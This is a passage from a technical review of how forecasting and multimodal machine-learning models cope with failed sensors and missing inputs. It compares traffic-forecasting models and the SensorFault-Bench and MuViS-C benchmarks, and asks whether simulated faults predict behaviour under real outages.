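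| Network | SOFTS, all working | SOFTS, half dark | SOFTS with regression, half dark | LCC, all working | LCC, half dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 42.9 | −7.4 | about 34 | 43.1 | 42.0 |
| PEMS04 | 62.8 | 35.8 | about 49 | 64.0 | 63.6 |
| PEMS08 | 39.2 | 29.1 | – | 40.2 | 49.0 |

LCC kept nearly all of its advantage, so the working half of the detectors must have provided almost everything the forecasts needed. Most of the harm to SOFTS came from the false averages. Oddly, losing half the detectors made LCC more accurate on PEMS08. Losing readings can't add information, so perhaps the predicted embeddings were less noisy than the real ones.

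Regression is a fairer comparison for LCC than averages because it estimates missing readings from the working detectors, and so uses the same information as LCC. It restored most of the lost advantage on PEMS03 and about half of it on PEMS04. LCC's error was still 13.9% lower on PEMS03 and 28.6% lower on PEMS04, though it was already about 3% lower on both networks when every detector worked. An agency that already fills gaps by regression would therefore gain much less from LCC than the fall to −7.4% suggests. LCC also takes 9% to 69% longer per forecast than the regression pipeline, which hardly matters when readings arrive every five minutes.

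The researchers then tested whether LCC's advantage came from completion itself or only from training with hidden detectors. They withheld the list of dark detectors from the trained LCC network, so it fell back on averages. With half of PEMS03 dark, its error rose by 33.4%, and they credit completion for LCC's success. But their figures suggest that the training helped too, because the network was still about 23% ahead of PatchTST, while ordinary SOFTS was 7.4% behind. On PEMS03, then, the training accounted for about 30 points of the improvement and completion for about 19. On PEMS08, the split was about 4 and 16.

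They did not test the simplest repair, which is to leave the dark detectors out of the pool. In the jammed-road example, that would give the correct average of 20. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Partial-Multivariate Model for Forecasting*, tested something similar with a transformer that mixes small random groups of inputs, such as 20 of the 862 sensors in a set of road-occupancy data. They left missing inputs out of the groups, and the error on the remaining inputs stayed about the same however many they removed. A version that mixed all the inputs, with zeros for the missing ones, became less accurate. Because the two versions differ in both group size and how they handle missing inputs, the test can't show which difference kept the error steady.

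Mixing brought little benefit on two other networks in the LCC tests, 4.4% for the electricity use of 321 customers and 0.7% for a sample of the road-occupancy sensors. With half the inputs gone, LCC's advantage over PatchTST was 4.3% and 1.5% respectively. The researchers conclude that a model that gains little from mixing loses little when inputs disappear. The road-occupancy result doesn't quite support this, because without completion the error was 7.1% higher, which would put the model more than 5% behind PatchTST.

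All these figures are averages of only two training runs. The failures were flagged and struck at random, so most dark detectors probably still had a working neighbour, whereas a power cut can disable every detector along a stretch of road. The scoring also ignores a mixing network's ability to use other detectors to estimate traffic at one that is dark for the whole window. PatchTST has no data to work from in that case. The researchers argue that operators can't check or act on such a forecast, but an agency would surely still want some estimate for that road.

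### Trained on two modalities, tested on one

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when an input disappears. Researchers can find out how much by training a second model that never had the input. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do More Modalities Always Help?* with classifiers that take a text and an image. They compared training and testing on both, training and testing on text alone, and training on both but testing on text alone.

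The experiments covered 27 combinations of model and data set, including hateful memes, chest X-rays with reports, and SNLI-VE, a task of judging whether an image supports a statement. In all 27, the model trained on both modalities did worse on text alone than a model trained only on text. Removing the image lowered F1 by 4.74 points on average, ranging from 0.08 to 20.29. The text-only models scored an average of 1.4 points below the models with both inputs, so the missing image accounts for less than a third of the loss. A few large losses dominate the average, though. In 11 of the 27 combinations, the model trained on both was less than one point behind the text-only model.

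The table shows F1 on SNLI-VE. In the cross-attention model, text and image features influence each other before classification. The CLIP model encodes text and image separately and averages the results, and BLIP-2 is a vision-language model. For the last column, Sui and colleagues trained on both complete examples and examples without the image.

| Model | Both, tested on both | Text, tested on text | Both, tested on text | Both, with practice on text alone, tested on text |
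|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 | 79.92 |
| CLIP, averaged | 76.62 | 76.52 | 74.15 | 76.31 |
| BLIP-2 | 81.72 | 77.51 | 70.64 | 75.05 |

The model that mixed text and image most closely lost the most when the image was missing, and training without the image recovered most of the shortfall. That training lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points when both modalities were present. Sui and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require retraining the original model, which is to rotate part of one layer towards the corresponding layer of a text-only model. On the cross-attention model, this raised F1 without the image to 74.41 and barely changed F1 with both modalities.

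These classifiers process one text and one image at a time and keep no memory between examples. The closest evidence on recurrent networks is older and comes from speech recognition. Chang, Braga and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, trained networks on 100,000 hours of YouTube clips to transcribe speech from the sound and a view of the speaker's mouth. They then tested them on very noisy sound with no video. An eight-layer LSTM trained on sound alone had a word error rate of 46.4%, compared with 51.5% for one trained on sound and video. Randomly removing the video during training lowered the second network's rate to 48.1%, which was still higher than that of the network trained on sound alone.

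The same treatment worked for conformers, which combine convolution with attention. A sound-only conformer had an error rate of 33.5% on the same test, one trained with video had 35.5%, and one trained with the video sometimes removed had 31.7%. Chang and colleagues call this surprising and don't fully explain it. If the difference is general, input dropout may protect recurrent networks less well than newer designs. But their LSTMs process each clip in both directions, which a live system can't do.

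### How much does a second modality add?

Making a model depend on an extra modality makes sense only if that modality improves the predictions, and it may do so less often than published results suggest. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) rebuilt 19 specialised methods for combining modalities and tuned them all under the same conditions, using nine data sets with between 2 and 23 modalities. They compared these methods with a simple baseline that encodes each modality separately and passes the results to a transformer that ignores absent modalities.

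None of the 19 methods reliably beat the baseline. The strongest, Coupled Mamba, had an estimated 30% chance of being more than 1% better, and on one medical data set it took 17 times as long to train. The baseline itself hardly beat the best single modality. It had an estimated 53% chance of being more than 1% better, while the single modality had a 41% chance of being more than 1% better than the baseline. Choosing the best modality for each data set after seeing the results makes the single modality look somewhat better than it is, but a system designer can make much the same choice using validation data.

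The researchers also removed modalities from hospital records that combine laboratory results, X-rays and electrocardiograms. Three methods designed for missing modalities did about as well as the baseline at every rate of removal. All four had trained on incomplete records, so this supports training on such records more than it supports any particular design. Six of the nine data sets include sequences, such as video, sound or heart traces, but none of the encoders they list is recurrent.

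### Keeping the inputs apart

One reply to the fragility argument is to mix the inputs later. *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition* (2026) distinguishes early fusion, which merges raw or lightly processed data, from late fusion, which first encodes each modality separately. In the most extreme form of late fusion, each modality has its own complete classifier and the system combines only their predictions. An ordinary GRU or LSTM is an extreme case of early fusion, since its first step, the product $W x_t$, mixes every input, and the hidden state carries the mixture forward.

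Older experiments on when to fuse inputs seem to contradict each other. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) found early fusion much less robust when an attacker corrupted one source, probably because the bad source affects how the network processes the clean ones. *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Barnum, Talukder and Yue, 2020) found that mixing sound and images in the first layer of a convolutional LSTM made it more robust to noise, but that study added noise to both inputs. Comparing inputs early can help separate signal from noise when all of them are a little unreliable, but it spreads the error when one is badly wrong. A dead sensor is more like a single badly wrong input, though neither study removed an input.

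Combinations of separately trained models can also be fragile. In *Lluna*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined frozen models, each trained on one modality, and measured how much more accurate the combination was than a single surviving model as the other modalities disappeared. Averaged over seven existing ways of combining models, this advantage shrank on all eight tasks. On six of them, the combination was less accurate than the surviving model alone once only one modality remained, even though that model's input had not changed.

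Their remedy gives the surviving models a direct route to the answer:

$$\hat{y} = g_{\text{private}}(p_1, \dots, p_N) + \tanh(s)\, g_{\text{common}}(z)$$

Each $p_i$ holds the features from one model, or zeros if that model is unavailable. The combined summary is $z$, and $s$ is a learned number that limits how far $z$ can correct the direct answer. With this design, the average gain stayed positive on all eight tasks. One task was to predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia. Balanced accuracy on incomplete inputs for that task was 84.2%, but it fell to 79.4% without the common part and to 65.6% without the direct part.

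Chang and colleagues used a stricter version of the same idea. They stacked a network for sound and video on top of one for sound alone, and skipped the upper network whenever the video was missing. In their tests, this was the only method that never did worse with more video, in training or in use, and it worked with both LSTMs and conformers. On very noisy sound with the video present, though, the stacked conformer had an error rate of 26.1%, against 24.3% for one trained with dropout. The design also requires sound to be always available, and no detector in a road network is guaranteed to be.

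The remaining reply is to apply input dropout to whole modalities, which sometimes makes a model less accurate when all its inputs are present. *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames* (2024) found that removing video more often in training helped a speech recogniser when most of the video was missing but made it worse on complete clips, because heavy dropout had made the network depend on the sound. *PULSE* (2026) trained a late-fusion transformer to recognise everyday activities from body sensors, removing modalities with a probability of 30%. F1 rose by 0.056 when motion capture was missing and by 0.074 when the inertial sensors were missing, although the second gain could be chance. F1 did not fall when all the sensors worked, so the large losses that Mena and colleagues reported for air pollution are not inevitable.

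### What an operator can measure before an outage

The LCC researchers suggest a check that needs no record of past failures. The operator trains a mixing model and a separate-forecasting model on complete data and compares their errors. If mixing lowers the error by almost nothing, the separate model is the safer choice. If mixing lowers it a lot, that gain is worth protecting, but the check can't show how much of it would remain during an outage.

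To separate the error caused by lost information from the error caused by the model's fragility, the operator can delete inputs from stored data in groups that would fail together, such as all the detectors on one power supply. The test also needs a third model, trained only on the remaining inputs. Suppose the mixing model's error is 10 with everything working and 18 with one group deleted, and the third model's error is 12. Then the lost information accounts for 2 of the 8 added points, and better training or a better repair could in principle remove the other 6. The LCC tests had no such third model, so we don't know how close LCC came to the best possible forecast from half a network.

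The last thing to weigh is how often such outages happen. If mixing lowers the error by $G$ in normal operation and raises it by $L$ during an outage, both measured against the separate model, it is still better on average as long as the share of time spent in outages is below

$$q = \frac{G}{G + L}$$

On PEMS03, $G$ is 42.9 and $L$ is 7.4, so even unrepaired SOFTS is the better choice unless half the detectors are down more than 85% of the time. For the road-occupancy sensors, where the gain is 0.7 and the loss without LCC's repair is about 5.5, the limit is about 11%. These averages weight an error at three in the morning the same as one in the evening rush, so an operator whose detectors tend to fail in heavy traffic should calculate $G$ and $L$ separately for those hours.

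## Do simulated failures show which model will hold up?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from good data that researchers damaged on purpose. The LCC researchers switched off detectors that had been working, and Gupta replaced valid plasma readings with zeros. When a real sensor fails, nobody knows what it would have read. In a simulation, researchers still have the true values, so they can run a network on the same window with and without the fault and attribute any difference to the fault.

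Simulated failures may be a fair way to screen out weak networks, because a network that fails an artificial test is unlikely to do better on a real road. But a ranking under artificial faults may not carry over, since real outages last longer, affect related sensors together and often have the same cause as whatever the network is trying to predict. Two benchmarks from 2026, with some authors in common, are among the most systematic attempts at such a screen.

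### Eight faults and three measures

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduced SensorFault-Bench, which has four forecasting tasks, each with 96 hours of hourly readings as input. In two tasks, the model predicts one quantity six hours ahead, either fine-particle pollution in Beijing from 12 inputs or a wind turbine's power from 65. In the other two, it predicts every input for the next 96 hours, with seven inputs for an electricity transformer and 862 for road occupancy around San Francisco.

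| Fault | What it does at full severity |
|---|---|
| Drift | Adds a constant 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Shrinks swings around the average to a quarter |
| Noise | Adds random noise of one standard deviation |
| Spike | Adds 7.5 standard deviations to one reading |
| Time stretch | Slows half the window to a fifth of its speed |
| Time compression | Speeds half the window up tenfold, then repeats the last value |
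| Stuck sensor | Repeats one value for practically the whole window |
| Missing data | Stops all inputs for half the window and holds their last values |

For each test window the benchmark draws a severity at random between 0 and 1. The severity also sets how many inputs the fault hits, from one up to half of them, except for missing data, which always hits all. The values to be forecast stay untouched. If $\text{MSE}_p$ is a model's mean squared error under fault $p$ and $\text{MSE}_c$ its error on clean data, the two other measures are

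$$\mathcal{D}_w = \max_p \frac{\text{MSE}_p}{\text{MSE}_c}, \qquad \text{MSE}_w = \max_p \text{MSE}_p$$

The first is the worst-scenario degradation and the second is the error under the worst fault. Both can understate the effect of severe faults, because each $\text{MSE}_p$ averages over all severities. For example, a fault that doubled a model's error only in the top tenth of the severity range would give a degradation of 1.1.

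The table shows each model's error on clean data, then its error under the fault that raises it most. The GRU is the only recurrent model. DLinear is a linear forecaster, ModernTCN uses convolutions, and TSMixer uses fully connected layers. The naive forecast repeats the last value for the first two tasks and the previous day for the others.

| Model | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer | Road occupancy |
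|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.281 → 0.352 | 0.346 → 0.368 | 0.664 → 0.707 | 0.726 → 0.932 |
| DLinear | 0.329 → 0.536 | 0.340 → 0.428 | 0.438 → 0.548 | 0.684 → 0.806 |
| ModernTCN | 0.301 → 0.452 | 0.336 → 0.397 | 0.462 → 0.562 | 0.575 → 0.728 |
| TSMixer | 0.359 → 0.414 | 0.353 → 0.443 | 0.475 → 0.555 | 0.631 → 0.814 |
| PatchTST | 0.338 → 0.465 | 0.354 → 0.426 | 0.431 → 0.566 | 0.453 → 0.759 |
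| Chronos-2 | 0.349 → 0.429 | 0.401 → 0.466 | 0.496 → 0.718 | 0.602 → 1.150 |
| Naive | 0.353 → 0.477 | 0.389 → 0.514 | 0.634 → 0.817 | 1.270 → 1.537 |

The GRU had the lowest error under faults on both short forecasts, and on the turbine its error rose by only 6%, although DLinear and ModernTCN had been slightly ahead on clean data.

The GRU's error also rose by only 6% on the transformer data, the smallest rise of any model, but here the figure is misleading because even without faults the GRU did worse than simply repeating the previous day. DLinear, ModernTCN, TSMixer and PatchTST all did better under their worst faults than the GRU did without any. Faulty inputs do little harm to a model that makes little use of them, which is why Windmann and colleagues report the three measures together.

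Chronos-2 is a large pretrained forecaster that received no training on these data sets. On clean data, its error was about the same as the naive forecast's for the Beijing air task and higher for the turbine task. On the other two tasks, it was far more accurate than the naive forecast on clean data, but it degraded more than any other model under faults, by 45% and 91%. A stuck sensor harmed it most on both. Windmann and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2 has to infer from context whether a flat line is a broken sensor or a quiet process, and that a fault mask might help, though they haven't tried one. None of the models received a mask, so the benchmark treats even missing data as a silent fault, and its results don't show how GRU-D and its relatives would perform.

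### The same design can pass and fail

Windmann and colleagues repeated the training with two more random seeds. The best model for each task and measure stayed the same, but PatchTST's degradation on the Beijing air data was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35 in the three runs. Its error on clean data stayed between 0.330 and 0.338.

To find out why, they looked at 14 versions of PatchTST from the bad run whose clean validation errors were within 3% of the best. The four that combined a wide internal representation with a high learning rate were vulnerable to spikes, with an average degradation of 2.39, compared with 1.33 for the other ten. The clean scores did not separate the two groups, and the usual selection rule happened to pick the most fragile version.

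This is probably the best argument for simulated faults. An engineer choosing between 14 nearly equal networks has no reason to prefer a fragile one, and a few hours of artificial spikes would show which ones are fragile. This variation also means that a score published for one trained network may not hold for another of the same design.

The worst fault also depends on what the models predict. When they predicted only the transformer's oil temperature instead of all seven quantities, still 96 hours ahead, the worst fault for all seven models changed from stuck or missing readings to noise or attenuation. At six hours ahead, the same change raised the GRU's degradation from 1.19 to 5.60. Its error on oil temperature without faults was only 0.022, so modest noise was large by comparison.

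### No training method helped everywhere

The researchers then applied seven methods for making models more robust. The table shows how much each method changed the degradation in the worst scenario in the first run, averaged over the five trained models (four for window normalisation). Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer | Road occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
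| Adversarial training | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
| Randomised training | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Practice on related faults | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| Averaging several models | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
| Randomised smoothing | +0.001 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.021 |
| Adaptive loss | −0.024 | +0.144 | +0.001 | −0.007 |
| Window normalisation (RevIN) | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |

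Adversarial training looks for the small change to the inputs that raises the error most, and trains the network on the changed inputs. It helped where noise and similar faults did the most damage, but slightly hurt on road occupancy, where stuck and missing readings were the most damaging. Training on related faults used seven kinds that the benchmark does not score, such as gradual drift and lost packets, so that no model trained on the faults in the test. In one run it appeared to help on every dataset, but in the other two its effect changed sign on the Beijing air and wind turbine data.

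RevIN subtracts each input's average over the current window, divides by its spread, and reverses both steps after the forecast. This lowered the clean error on the transformer and road data, so an engineer who looked only at clean results would have adopted it. Under faults, it made degradation worse on all four datasets. Windmann and colleagues suggest this may be because a constant offset or a stuck value changes the window's average and spread, so the network rescales everything from that input wrongly. PatchTST has the same step built in, which may partly explain why its error rose by 68% on road occupancy.

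### One damaged sensor at a time

The second benchmark, MuViS-C, comes from *Reliable Virtual Sensing*. A virtual sensor estimates something hard to measure, such as a tyre's temperature, from sensors that are easier to fit. The benchmark covers nine data sets from air quality, wearables, batteries, a simulated chemical plant, racing and other driving. It applies ten kinds of fault to each input in turn, at 20 severities up to three standard deviations. For a racing car with 22 inputs, that makes 4,400 tests of each model.

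Its main measure, relative error, is the average root mean squared error over all these tests divided by the root mean squared error on clean data. This ratio is not comparable with SensorFault-Bench's, because it averages over faults while SensorFault-Bench takes the worst one, and because a ratio of 1.5 in root mean squared error becomes 2.25 in mean squared error.

A model with a 1 in the table's first column would have the lowest clean error on every data set. The last column covers a detected fault, where the system replaces the faulty input with its training average. The last three rows show the same transformer as the row above them, but trained differently.

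| Model | Clean error | Relative error, undetected faults | Relative error, faulty input replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.449 | 1.281 | 1.358 |
| CatBoost | 1.297 | 1.385 | 1.500 |
| xLSTM-Mixer (recurrent) | 1.222 | 1.529 | 1.609 |
| ModernTCN | 1.027 | 2.112 | 2.068 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.889 | 1.395 | 1.429 |
| Transformer | 1.329 | 1.716 | 1.718 |
| … with input dropout (ISensD) | 1.687 | 1.482 | 1.034 |
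| … with fault pretraining | 1.601 | 1.272 | 1.208 |
| … with adversarial training | 1.764 | 1.253 | 1.275 |

XGBoost and CatBoost, both built from decision trees, held up well without any special training. One likely reason is that each split in a tree depends only on whether a reading is above or below a threshold, so a wildly wrong value does no more harm than a moderately high one.

The recurrent model had a lower clean error than the trees, so its mediocre relative error makes it look worse under faults than it was. Its average absolute error under faults was within 1% of XGBoost's and 4% above CatBoost's. Adversarial training gave the best relative error in the table, but it reduced accuracy on clean data so much that its absolute error under faults was only 3% below the ordinary transformer's.

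The scores for two of the training methods may also be inflated, because both methods used offsets and noise, which are among the ten test faults. Brandt and colleagues' fault pretraining trains the model on them, and the settings for adversarial training were chosen using them. SensorFault-Bench avoids this overlap by using different faults for practice and testing.

According to the paper's summary, every model became worse than always guessing the average in at least one setting across the nine data sets. In the paper's results, xLSTM-Mixer did so on seven of them, all except coarse-particle pollution and heart rate. On one of the racing sets, the mildest severity of a single fault on a single input was enough. This measure picks out the worst of thousands of tests, so it is a poor summary of typical behaviour. Averaged over all faults, xLSTM-Mixer's error was 43% of the error from guessing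 the average.

Results also varied widely between data sets. ModernTCN had the lowest error under faults for heart rate and the highest for tyre temperature. On the chemical plant data, most models' performance fell by less than 1%, while on the battery data every model's error at least doubled. A team that tested only on data from a plant like this one could easily conclude that sensor faults hardly matter.

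### Why input dropout needs a detector

ISensD's relative error was 1.482 when faults went undetected and 1.034 when a detector caught them and the faulty inputs were replaced by the average. Detection lowered the error because the replaced inputs match ISensD's training, which sets deleted inputs to zero, the average on normalised data. An undetected fault can leave an input stuck at three standard deviations, which the training did not include.

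ISensD lost only 2% when a fault clipped the readings, because clipping pulls them towards the average and at full severity replaces them with it. It did worst with noise, where its relative error was 1.89, slightly higher than the ordinary transformer's 1.84. Over all undetected faults, its absolute error was about 10% higher than the ordinary transformer's, so input dropout did more harm than good here without a detector.

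Detecting faults also helped little by itself. For most of the other models, replacing the faulty input with its mean value gave about the same relative error as leaving the average fault in place. Many of the simulated faults are mild, and a slightly wrong reading is often better than none. Combining detection with a network trained to handle missing inputs helped much more, cutting the transformer's error by 24% compared with ordinary training.

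ISensD performs worse than the ordinary transformer on clean data. On these averages, it does better overall only if one sensor is out more than about 40% of the time, assuming a detector that never misses a fault or raises a false alarm. Its clean-data performance may be worse than it needs to be. The benchmark's version picks at random from all combinations of inputs, which deletes half of them on average. With 22 inputs, only about one training example in four million is complete, or two or three during all of the training on the largest racing set. Deleting one or two sensors at a time would match the test better and might hurt clean-data performance less, but the benchmark did not include this version.

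### Simulating the wrong gaps

Even when all the gaps are simulated, testing on the wrong kind can lead to the wrong choice of model. In the comparison of three classifiers by Zhao and colleagues, this mistake lowered balanced accuracy by 1.14 points on average. Choosing a classifier on long gaps and then using it on scattered ones lowered it by 1.84 points, while the reverse lowered it by 0.44, which could be chance.

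This happened because one classifier, MiniRocket, was usually the best on scattered gaps. Testing on long gaps more often led to choosing one of the other two, which then scored 10 to 15 points below the best on scattered gaps. MiniRocket was still a reasonable choice for long gaps, so picking it by mistake did little harm. This asymmetry probably depends on these three classifiers and may not apply to others.

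The mismatch changed which classifier was chosen in about a third of comparisons, and in 37% of those the classifier chosen under the mismatch did better. Even with the right gap pattern, validation missed the best classifier 27% of the time when gaps were scattered and 33% of the time when they were long, losing 2.06 and 2.49 points on average. Small validation sets therefore caused a larger loss than the mismatch did. However, these gaps differed only in their arrangement, while recorded outages may differ from simulated ones in several ways at once.

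A harsher kind of simulation removes most of the inputs for good. In variable-subset forecasting, a model trains on every input but has only some of them when it makes predictions. Hao, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Precise Recovery Necessary?*, kept a random 15%, which for the 207 Los Angeles detectors of METR-LA leaves 31, and scored the forecasts for those alone. They trained a network to fill in the missing inputs together with the forecaster, using the loss

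$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imputation}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forecast}}$$

so that the fills would serve the forecast as well as resemble the missing data. Setting $\alpha$ near ½ worked best. With a forecaster called MTGNN, the mean absolute error on METR-LA was 4.54 when the missing inputs were simply left out and 3.28 with the fills. With all 207 detectors available it was 3.49, so the forecasts from 31 detectors appeared to beat the forecasts from all of them.

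Hao and colleagues reasonably conclude that exact recovery is unnecessary. They also conclude that some inputs are redundant or harmful, but their comparison doesn't establish this. The version with fills had an extra network and had trained on a new random subset in each of 100 rounds, while the version with all detectors had neither advantage. The missing control is the jointly trained system with every detector switched on. Joint training clearly mattered, since fills from a separately trained network gave an error of 8.75, much worse than no fills.

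### What a simulation leaves out

Neither benchmark estimates how often each fault happens, and the ranking of models can depend on those frequencies. In MuViS-C, the transformer with adversarial training had a relative error of 1.348 under noise and 1.509 with a stuck sensor. With fault pretraining, the errors were 1.534 and 1.456. If these were the only two faults, pretraining would be the better choice only where stuck sensors were more than about 3.5 times as common as noisy ones. An operator can often find out how common each fault is. California's traffic archive, for example, sorted every detector into a fault category each night, and records like these can be used to weight the scores.

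Real faults can also affect several sensors at once. Windmann and colleagues mention a buoy whose low battery affected every temperature sensor. MuViS-C damages one input at a time, so it can't represent this. SensorFault-Bench damages up to half of the inputs, but picks them at random. Suppose a buoy had 12 inputs, four of them temperature sensors, and a fault hit six. The chance that it hit all four temperature sensors would be only 3%, so in nearly every test the network would still have at least one good temperature reading.

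Outages can last much longer than 48 hours, the longest gap in SensorFault-Bench. When Windmann and colleagues prepared the turbine data, they dropped every channel with a long gap, and each of those gaps lasted more than 35 days. That was sensible for a clean data set, but it replaced the real failures with shorter, artificial ones.

Simulated faults are also independent of what is happening in the world. The detector in the earlier example fails mostly during traffic jams, when forecasts are hardest and most useful. A benchmark that places faults at random makes them equally likely in a jam and on an empty road.

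Recorded data also lacks feedback, because the turbine or car behaves as it did on the day, whatever the model predicts. If a controller had acted on a bad estimate, the later readings would have been different, but the recording doesn't contain them. Brandt and colleagues restored the feedback by corrupting a wheel-speed sensor in a car while it was driving itself, though they still designed the fault.

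### Comparing the two rankings

Windmann and colleagues say that a low degradation score is evidence of robustness only to the faults they tested, and they call for field studies that rank the same models under simulated and recorded faults. Neither benchmark includes such a comparison. Of the studies described so far, Zhu and colleagues' work on StableMiss comes closest. StableMiss beat NeuMiss on simulated data when the share of missing inputs changed, and again on the Chengdu road speeds, where the share had changed naturally. But this comparison covers only one pair of models, and the faults were ordinary missing values.

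A fuller test would start with an operator's maintenance log. Researchers would pick out past failures, run several frozen models on the readings that actually arrived, and rank them by error. They would then injure clean data from the same site and rank the models again. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With seven models, a single swap between neighbours gives 0.964.

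Windmann and colleagues used this measure to check whether their rankings were repeatable. They redrew the test windows and the simulated faults several times, and the rankings by error under the worst fault always correlated at 0.857 or higher. The rankings are therefore repeatable, but they could still be consistently wrong about which model will hold up under real faults.

The hard part is finding failures during which researchers can score the forecasts, because if the failed sensor is the one being forecast, there is no true value to compare with. On a freeway, they could score only the detectors that kept working, as the LCC researchers did. For a turbine, the power meter may have run normally while other channels were down for those 35 days or more, and the source archive still holds the readings.
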